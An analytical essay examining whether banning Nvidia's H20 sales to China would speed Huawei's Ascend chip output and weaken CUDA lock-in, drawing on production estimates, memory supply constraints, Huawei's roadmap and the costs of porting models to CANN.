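# Would denying China the H20 speed Huawei's Ascend chips and weaken CUDA lock-in?

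## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the American market leader, designed for sale in China. Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Nvidia responded in late 2023 with the H20, which calculates slowly enough to meet the limits but has plenty of fast memory. The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, whose AI chips are called Ascend. Huawei's best Ascend chip in 2025 was the 910C, which joins two dies (pieces of processed silicon) in one package.

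Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and the many libraries and tools built on it. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. A firm that moves its work from one to the other spends money and engineers' time, and loses performance. If these losses outweigh the gain, the firm stays with its supplier, which economists call lock-in.

The US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, then promised in July to license them again. Officials defended the reversal by arguing that withholding the H20 would make Huawei produce more chips and improve its software sooner, while selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

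### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, gave the best-known version of this claim on CNBC on 15 July 2025. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In the same interview, he granted that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, and wanted America to stay one step ahead of whatever China could build, "so they keep buying our chips" (Quartz, *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*). The H20, which he ranked fourth best among American chips, was supposed to provide that lead.

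David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, talked more about Huawei than about developers. On the same day, he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should use it to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his argument that H20 shipments would also blunt Huawei's push for a larger share of the global market. In an October interview posted on Dailymotion, Sacks said that selling China nothing would accelerate its desire for independence from American technology. He also said that America will have won if its technology holds 80 per cent of the world market in five years.

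Market share can be a misleading measure of Huawei's progress. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips in China and Huawei sells 50. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei's share rises from a third to 100 per cent, even if Huawei makes no more chips. The same caution applies to a forecast from the research firm Bernstein, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent.

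Bernstein's analysts opposed a ban in 2025, arguing that Chinese chips already outperformed the H20 and that stopping its sale would give Huawei the market. Lutnick also favours selling, but his reasoning requires the H20 to be slightly better than what China can make. If it is worse, only CUDA can explain why anyone in China would still buy it, and the argument depends entirely on software.

*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, makes the longer-term case. It concedes that Huawei was already investing in AI chips, but argues that a shortage caused by the United States would enlarge Huawei's market and so increase its investment. Huawei also has a large base of phones and other devices outside the United States, so foreign buyers would have a reason to buy everything from Huawei if its data-centre chips came close to Nvidia's.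 Brookings therefore recommends that the United States sell China highly capable chips, though not the most capable. The paper doesn't estimate how much extra investment a ban would cause or how many chips that investment would yield.

### The case against

Three days after Lutnick's interview, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to him in opposition. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he argued that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms could make, above all in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. He said that H20s had directly enabled the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop its reasoning model R1, and cited reports that Tencent had trained a large model on them.

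The Committee replied to the Huawei argument that Nvidia could produce H20s on a scale no Chinese maker could match, so a ban was unlikely to "simply shift demand to domestic Chinese alternatives". In Moolenaar's view, officials who called the H20 obsolete should have compared it with the chips that Chinese buyers could get at home in useful numbers.

In a second letter, on 25 August, Moolenaar agreed that sales could prolong Chinese reliance on American hardware (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He proposed allowing only chips marginally better than the best that China makes at commercial scale, and holding China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's. The two camps therefore agree about lock-in more than their rhetoric suggests. They differ over how much computing power America should sell China to maintain that reliance, and over whether Huawei could fill the gap if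 America sold none.

### Is the H20 better or worse than Huawei's chip?

How the H20 compares with Huawei's 910C depends on which figure one uses. The H20 figures below come from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a study by an engineer at the Chinese insurer Taikang of how to run a large model on 16 H20s. The 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The makers quote arithmetic speed for numbers of different lengths, 8 bits for the H20 and 16 for the 910C. US export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H20's TPP is 8 × 296 = 2,368, and the 910C's is 16 × 780 = 12,480.

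| | H20 | Ascend 910C | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (TPP) | 2,368 | 12,480 | Training; reading a user's prompt |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 128 GB | How large a model, and how many users at once, a chip can hold |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | Generating the answer |

The 910C is more than five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. Bernstein's later report on the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, ranked chips by TPP, as Cao reported in the *South China Morning Post*. If its analysts also judged the H20 by TPP, their verdict follows from that gap. TPP is also the right measure for training, the work of building a model from data. Training needs bandwidth too, but *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, finds that processing speed is typically the limit.

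Inference, or running a finished model, has two stages. The chip first reads the prompt, many words at a time, and arithmetic is again the limit. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and must fetch the model's stored numbers from memory for each piece. In Liu's example, where a DeepSeek-type model answers 64 requests together, the chip performs about 11 operations for each byte it fetches. An H20 can perform 74 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so with its memory running at 80 per cent of full speed, it uses only 12 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. A 910C could perform about 244, going by the figures in the table, so most of its extra capacity would go unused at this stage, and the H20 would be faster because it has 25 per cent more bandwidth.

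The Committee was right in this sense, which is narrower than the letter's wording. The H20's memory is faster but smaller. Size also matters. In one arrangement Liu analyses, the H20s run out of memory at around 70 simultaneous requests, although a different arrangement raises the limit to about 644.

Estimates of performance in use favour the H20 by more than bandwidth alone would suggest. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts it 20 per cent ahead of Nvidia's H100 at inference and the 910C at roughly 60 per cent of the H100, which would make the H20 about twice as fast as the 910C. This ratio is rough, because it divides one second-hand estimate by another. Huawei's engineers report better results for Ascend. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on a system of 384 Ascend chips, which produced 1,943 tokens (word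 fragments) a second per chip while generating answers. Per unit of arithmetic speed, this beat published results for the H100 and for the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. That measure is a poor guide to how Ascend compares with the H20, because dividing by the H20's low arithmetic speed would inflate its score. The result does show that Ascend chips can serve a leading model well when Huawei tunes the whole system.

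Huawei's next chips do not quickly settle its competition with Nvidia either. The Ascend 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 950DT matches the H20's 4 TB/s, but Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026, three years after the H20 appeared.

Whichever chip is better, buyers can switch to Huawei's 910C only if Huawei makes enough of them. US regulations treat a foreign product as a reason to drop a control only if it is comparable in quality and available "in sufficient quantities". Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* likewise says that Chinese AI chips have long been competitive on cost, but that there have been fewer of them.

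### Four links

Between a ban on the H20 and a stronger Huawei there are four steps.

1. Buyers who cannot get the H20 turn to Huawei. They do not go without, choose another Chinese maker or obtain Nvidia chips elsewhere.
2. Their orders raise Huawei's output of Ascend chips, now or later.
3. Wider use of Ascend improves CANN.
4. Developers who leave CUDA do not return to it.

Chinese buyers have several ways to avoid Huawei. Cambricon and Moore Threads also design AI chips in China. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that US rules let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services. Some firms hold stockpiles or buy through intermediaries, and others will accept less computing power. If buyers lose 100 H20s and 40 of those orders go to Huawei (the numbers are invented), the ban can add at most 40 chips to Huawei's orders.

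Those orders would lead to more chips right away only if Huawei has spare production capacity. If it already sells everything it can make, they would mean a longer queue and perhaps a higher price. The Institute for Progress thinks Huawei is in this second position, and concludes that American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. The Brookings argument could still hold in the longer run, because secure demand and higher revenue could pay for factories that open years later. But this requires that Huawei's constraint be money rather than machinery or memory.

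CANN could improve even if Ascend output hardly changed. Software gets better when capable people use it heavily, find its faults and write what is missing, and a few strong laboratories may do more of this than many government offices. The Institute for Progress concedes, against its own position, that a complete ban could plausibly lead Beijing to direct scarce Ascend chips to DeepSeek, whose engineers could upgrade Huawei's software. But it also observes that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei while DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, which suggests that much of this help would come with or without a ban.

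The claim also requires that developers who leave CUDA don't return. Lock-in can help Huawei here, because a firm that has rewritten its code and trained its staff for CANN would have to do some of that work again to go back. But a firm can also keep using CUDA on the Nvidia chips it owns while using CANN on new Ascends, and developers who work in both have not left CUDA in the sense the claim requires. Many Nvidia chips are already installed, including about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025, as the Institute for Progress estimates.

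### What selling must achieve

Even if all four steps hold, selling the H20 would not necessarily restrain Huawei, because Chinese firms could buy H20s while continuing to build up Huawei's alternative. The case for selling also requires that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia, even as policy changes in Washington and Beijing and Huawei's chips improve.

*Back to the Future*, by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, gives the best reasons to doubt this. It agrees with Lutnick about the near term, when Nvidia would find willing buyers because CUDA is far easier to use than CANN. But after several years of tightening controls, those buyers have every reason to hedge against more. Lutnick's promise to stay one step ahead also creates a perverse incentive, because if America permits better chips whenever Huawei improves, China can obtain better American chips by supporting Huawei.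 Chinese commentators who oppose buying reason similarly. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese debate over the H200, they cite the H20 as proof that America can quickly withdraw what it has granted.

Announcing the strategy may have damaged it. According to OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, senior Chinese leaders found the "addicted" remark insulting, and Beijing's push away from foreign chips intensified. Lutnick has still kept to the same formula. In April 2026, after the H200 had been approved for China, he told senators that America was not selling its best chips there "under any circumstance", according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026).

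The ban's effect is the difference between Huawei's progress with H20 sales and its progress without them, given what Beijing would have done anyway. Huawei's growth after April 2025 doesn't measure that difference. Beijing was already doing a good deal before the American ban, and Rhodium Group points to energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, though officials left them unenforced. The comparison must also hold American controls on chipmaking equipment fixed, since the case for selling chips assumes that Huawei's factories stay constrained.

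Beijing's intentions are the hardest part to determine. In December 2025, Sacks said of the H200 that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Law, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations that month, thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. If McGuire is right, Beijing would admit American chips on good enough terms, and Washington's decisions can still affect Huawei's sales. If the refusal is settled policy, Huawei has a protected market whatever Washington decides, and a ban would add little to that protection.

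## Is Huawei held back by a lack of buyers or a lack of chips?

Suppose Huawei can make 100 chips a month and has orders for 150. If a ban on the H20 brings it 40 more orders, it still makes 100 chips, and the unfilled orders rise from 50 to 90.

Over several years, the same orders could have a larger effect, because they would help pay for new factories and give Huawei's suppliers more reason to expand. Chipmakers also find more of the causes of defects as they process more wafers, but extra orders don't help with this unless they lead to more chips being made.

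### Output in 2025: 200,000 or 800,000?

In Senate testimony in early June 2025, Lutnick put China's output of advanced chips at about 200,000. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), he was referring to chips for AI training or smartphones, but Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones, so the figure makes sense only for AI chips. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He also warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

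Estimates from outside the government were about four times as high. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascends in 2025, counting both the 910C and the older, single-die 910B. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000. After the year ended, the market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped, out of 1.65 million from all Chinese vendors, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000, but its Huawei figure combines other analysts' estimates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

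Confusing dies with chips can't explain the gap, because IDC counted finished cards. Even if all 812,000 were dies and every chip used two, Huawei would still have shipped 406,000 chips, twice Kessler's number.

A better explanation is that the officials meant the chips Huawei could produce in China, while IDC counted the chips Huawei shipped. Many of the shipped chips contained dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Export controls barred Huawei from buying these dies, but it bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

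Each 910C needs two dies, so TSMC's 2.9 million dies could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs before losses. Huawei put some of the dies into 910Bs, which need only one. In Patel and colleagues' model, 653,000 of the 805,000 Ascends shipped in 2025 were 910Cs, so that year's shipments needed about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 were mostly 910Bs, so they needed at most 760,000. Even if one chip in five failed during packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used fewer than 2.8 million dies over the two years. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend Huawei shipped in that time, so Kessler and IDC could both be right.

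Analysts disagree about how many dies SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, added to this stock. Patel and colleagues call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", arguing that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a small share of its capacity. A JP Morgan estimate reported by 3DTested is closer to the officials' figure. It puts Huawei's supply of Chinese-made dies at 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025, enough for about 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs after the same packaging losses.

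Whichever estimate is right, the 812,000 shipments are poor evidence that the H20 ban raised output. Huawei had bought the TSMC wafers and stockpiled much of the memory before the ban began.

### From wafer to finished chip

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and expected it to reach 60,000 in 2026. A standard wafer fits roughly 80 dies of the size used in the 910C. TechNode (2025) reported that the bank Mizuho put the 910C's yield, the share that works, at around 30 per cent. If that rate applies to dies, 10,000 wafers a month would give 240,000 good dies a month. At two dies per 910C, that is enough for 1.4 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses.

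Huawei could therefore make far more than 800,000 chips with less than a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity. But SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share, because phone processors are smaller and make better business sense at low yields. Extra Ascend orders could persuade SMIC to make more Ascends and fewer phone chips.

The Ascend 950 should also get more chips from each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei cut the area of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, and notes that yield falls exponentially as dies grow. If 30 per cent of the larger dies work, about 48 per cent of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density. A wafer would then yield about 69 good dies instead of 24. Both chips use two dies, so the number of chips per wafer would nearly triple, but each 950 has only about two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed.

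The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024, Washington announced controls on selling it to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks, and Patel and colleagues put the total stockpile at 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, to add only about 2 million stacks in 2026, and concluded that Ascend output would fall that year.

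They also point out that Beijing, in trade talks with Washington, asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or to better machines for printing chips.

The forecast of a fall now looks wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably not true HBM |
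| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips, the 950PRs, avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory. Huawei designed them for processing prompts, where memory speed matters less, though Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but computing power rises by only about half. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and the same conversion gives about 575,000 for Patel and colleagues' 2025 figures.

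It is less certain that HBM was the limit in 2025, the year of the H20 ban. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of the year, but Epoch AI later estimated that the stockpile still held enough for at least 280,000 more 910Cs. If Epoch AI is right, extra orders might have led Huawei to build some of those chips sooner. That would have left less memory for 2026, so the ban could have moved production forward without increasing the total.

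Packaging, the last step, joins the dies and memory into one chip. Epoch AI regards it as a relative strength of Chinese industry, though the larger packages Huawei plans will be harder to make. A failed package can waste good memory. If one package in five fails and its memory is lost, Huawei uses ten stacks of HBM for every working 910C instead of eight.

Evidence from late 2026 still suggests that Huawei is held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than a lack of buyers. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker told The Information that one unit of a recent type cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report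 relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but Huawei's price increases are consistent with it. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the price of Huawei's 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. More expensive memory explains part of that increase, but Huawei would struggle to pass the cost on if it were short of customers.

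DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) attributes Chinese vendors' small share of the world market to low yields, unstable HBM supply and CUDA's dominance. CUDA's dominance limits demand for Ascend, but in 2026 demand still exceeded what Huawei could make.

### Could more money relieve the shortage?

Higher prices do give Huawei more to invest. A 20 per cent price increase on the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $2 billion, although memory suppliers would take much of it. But Huawei was already investing heavily before the H20 ban. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

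Demand is more likely to raise output through the memory maker CXMT, which had capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025 and could switch more of its ordinary production to HBM if Huawei paid enough. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That growth would raise Ascend output much more than another few hundred thousand unfilled orders would.

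Such a conversion takes time. In September 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an Ascend, so even if CXMT had started extra wafers on the day the H20 ban began, the resulting Ascends would have appeared in September, two months after Washington promised to allow sales again. A ban that CXMT and its investors expected to last could have a larger effect, because they would plan around it. But CXMT's sales of ordinary memory are booming, so it doesn't obviously need Huawei's orders to finance expansion.

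### The roadmap and the H20 ban

On 18 September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced four chips for the next three years (*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025). The speeds below are for operations on 8-bit numbers, of which the H20 performs 296 trillion a second.

| Chip | Date promised in 2025 | Trillion operations a second | Memory | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
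| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | On sale, in limited quantities |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | Large systems in testing; volume supply due around the new year |
| 960 | Late 2027 | 2,000 | Twice the 950's size and bandwidth | Training version moved up to early 2027 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 4,000 | At least 1.5 times the 960's bandwidth | Not yet due |

Xu said the two 950s would use HBM of Huawei's own design, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Someone still has to manufacture this memory, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named its supplier. Huawei's engineering work does seem real, as a paper on its HBM appears in the draft programme of a leading chip conference in February 2027, according to the Japanese site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

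Huawei has roughly kept to its dates, but volumes are harder to establish. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", groups of up to 384 chips that work as one computer, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, 1,000 supernodes would contain 384,000 chips, compared with about 115,000 in the 300 systems Xu reported a year earlier. Supernodes using the 950 had also entered commercial use. Huawei planned to rent out clusters of 950s in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

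The 960 will arrive early but in smaller systems. Huawei promised a supernode of 15,488 chips, but the version it presented in 2026 has 4,096. Experts cited in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (三立新聞網, Taiwan, 2026) attribute the cut to limited capacity and limited HBM supply. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT, the training version of the chip, will rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules bar both companies from selling to China.

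The H20 ban is unlikely to have caused the 950 designs. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, less than a year after the ban began, and a new AI chip normally takes longer than that to design and test. The 950DT may have been well advanced by the spring of 2025. According to a press report copied on the forum SemiWiki, it is the chip Huawei called the 910D internally, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that samples of the 910D could arrive by late May 2025. The source linking the two chips is weak, but other parts of the programme clearly predate the ban. Xu says research on UnifiedBus, the technology that links the chips in a supernode, began in 2019, and he presented the supernode strategy at Huawei's 2024 conference.

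American policy as a whole had a larger influence. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Xu said on stage that export controls had forced Huawei to build its own supply chain. Those controls include the limits on HBM, which probably explain the 950PR's slower memory, and earlier bans on chips better than the H20. The three months without H20 licences could still have affected how many 950s Huawei planned to make, its decision to publish a roadmap, or the design of the 970, whose specifications Huawei had not settled in September 2025.

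### Huawei's own account

At Huawei's conference on 17 September 2026, a journalist asked Xu how the company would encourage Chinese developers to train models on Ascend. He replied that Huawei's supply mattered, not how hard it pushed developers, according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). He said Huawei could not meet demand even within China, so it had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He expected supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps later in China. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) calls this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

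Huawei has reasons to talk about a shortage. It makes Ascend look sought after and encourages customers to order early, and Xu used the same answer to urge suppliers to expand faster. Talk of a shortage also draws attention away from software, which his colleague Liao Heng described in that session as Ascend's original obstacle. In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had instead predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). Still, Xu's account matches the price increases and the reports of customers hunting for memory, and telling foreign buyers to wait is a poor way to win sales.

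The 2025 figures are better evidence than the 2026 shortage of whether Huawei could sell everything it makes if Nvidia's chips were freely available, because some of the buyers in Huawei's 2026 queue might leave. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times. That was more than twice Huawei's total, but Huawei still shipped almost exactly the number that Patel and colleagues had predicted from its supplies of dies and memory. Some of its customers were under official pressure to buy Chinese, but Huawei apparently found buyers for nearly all the chips it could make.

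## How hard is it for Chinese firms to leave CUDA?

Firms that bought Ascend chips in 2025 didn't necessarily leave CUDA, because they could run finished models on Ascend and keep training new ones on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were still largely doing this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

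### CUDA and CANN, layer by layer

"CUDA" is a loose name for several layers of software, and Huawei has had to build a counterpart to each.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Language for writing kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Compiler, which turns kernels into instructions for the chip | NVCC | BiSheng |
| Libraries of ready-made, tuned kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | CANN's operator libraries |
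| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Support in PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write models | Built in | An add-on, torch_npu |

A developer who works only in PyTorch rarely touches the other layers. Developers who write kernels face the largest differences. In CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, the chip runs thousands of threads at once, and its caches fetch much of the data automatically. In Ascend C, the programmer controls data movement directly. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a kernel copies a piece of data into a small buffer on the chip, computes with it, and copies the result out. Separate units do these jobs at the same time, and the programmer sets up queues so that each unit starts only when its data is ready.

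Because of these differences, CUDA kernel tasks don't carry over to Ascend mechanically, according to the Huawei engineers who built *CANN Bench*, a test of AI-written Ascend kernels (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026). To narrow the gap, Huawei promised in *Ascend* (2025) that its next chips would also support programming by threads, the style that CUDA uses.

### Porting one model

Suppose a firm has a small language model written in PyTorch for Nvidia chips. If the model uses only standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, an engineer can move it to Huawei's chips by installing torch_npu and changing the device name in the code from "cuda" to "npu". PyTorch then calls Huawei's kernels instead of Nvidia's.

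Now suppose the firm has also written its own CUDA kernel for one step, which adds two sets of numbers and then rescales each row to a standard size. After the addition, the kernel computes, for each number x in a row,

y = w × x / √(mean of x² over the row + ε),

where w is a weight the model has learned and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, includes this step with sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B model: 32 rows of 1,024 numbers, with 56 calls each time the model runs.

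PyTorch can't translate the firm's CUDA code, so an engineer has to rewrite it in Ascend C. She divides the rows among the chip's cores, reserves space in the on-chip buffer and writes the code that copies the data. The buffer works in blocks of 32 bytes. A row of 1,024 16-bit numbers fills exactly 64 blocks, but a row of 1,000 would fill 62.5, so she would need extra code for the half block.

She must then check the results, because a kernel can compile and still be wrong. Adding up 1,024 squares in 16-bit arithmetic, for instance, can lose too much precision. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) finds that AI models often produce such nearly correct kernels when they write Ascend C, and attributes this to the language's strict hardware rules and the shortage of public examples.

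Tuning comes last, and it can greatly affect the model's speed. In *AscendGYM*'s measurements, the operation that the new kernel performs takes 8.77 per cent of the model's computing time. If the kernel ran at a fifth of its proper speed, the whole model would take about 35 per cent longer. Most of the tuning concerns the movement of data. Data movement limited speed in 63 per cent of the 1,060 test cases that Gao and colleagues analysed, while matrix arithmetic did so in only 11 per cent.

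### Running finished models on Ascend

Inference is easier to move off CUDA than training. The model no longer changes, so engineers can compare the Ascend version's answers with the Nvidia version's. A chip failure also interrupts only some users' requests.

The strongest case is DeepSeek, which already serves a substantial amount of traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s and released the code in December 2026. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had already processed most of that text and saved the results. The figures don't include the number of chips used, so we can't tell from them whether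 Ascend was cheaper or more expensive than Nvidia. But DeepSeek seems satisfied, since it plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Training new ones

Training is harder to move off CUDA because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results for weeks. One failed chip can halt the run, and a small error in one kernel can spread through the whole model.

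In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend, but that the company couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The report relied on anonymous sources, but DeepSeek's later behaviour is consistent with the report.

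Huawei had more success with its own models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the company's Pangu team, describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team used 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, which is respectable for a model of this type. But it had first run simulations to choose a design that suited Ascend, so a laboratory that wanted to train its existing design would have had more work to do.

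DeepSeek-R1-Safe is weaker evidence that Chinese firms can leave CUDA than its name suggests. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, by the American AI researcher Ng (2025), cites the model's training on 1,000 Ascend chips as a sign of China's progress. But Huawei and Zhejiang University made the model by retraining DeepSeek's R1 to be safer, and DeepSeek had already done the most demanding part, pre-training, on Nvidia chips.

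As of 17 June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). Two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's latest flagship (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese chips in just over a month, without ever reverting to an earlier saved version. It didn't name the chips, but 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that they were Ascends. Meituan also reports that LongCat scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6.

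### What the move costs

LongCat shows that a firm outside Huawei can train a large, competitive model on Ascend, but that doing so takes a lot of work. Meituan began working with Chinese chips in 2023. Its engineers wrote their own kernels for attention and other central operations, and rewrote basic ones to make them more accurate. Nvidia's customers can usually use ready-made kernels for such operations. The speech-technology company iFlytek also began a joint project with Huawei in 2023, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters.

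Breakdowns are another difficulty. Meituan cut its daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent, partly by handling HCCL errors better, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*.

The loss of speed depends heavily on how well engineers tune the software. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), another Huawei paper, reports that Ascend-specific improvements increased chip utilisation by 35 per cent. Without them, the same training would have taken 35 per cent more chip time.

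Meituan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the chips' capacity a firm outside Huawei used in training. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and processed about a trillion tokens a day, so each of 50,000 chips would have performed about 67 trillion useful operations a second. That is 9 per cent of a 910C's capacity, or about 17 per cent of a 910B's if Meituan used those single-die chips. The estimate ignores the extra work of handling long texts, so Meituan probably did somewhat better, but it still seems to have fallen well short of the 30 per cent that Huawei's own team achieved.

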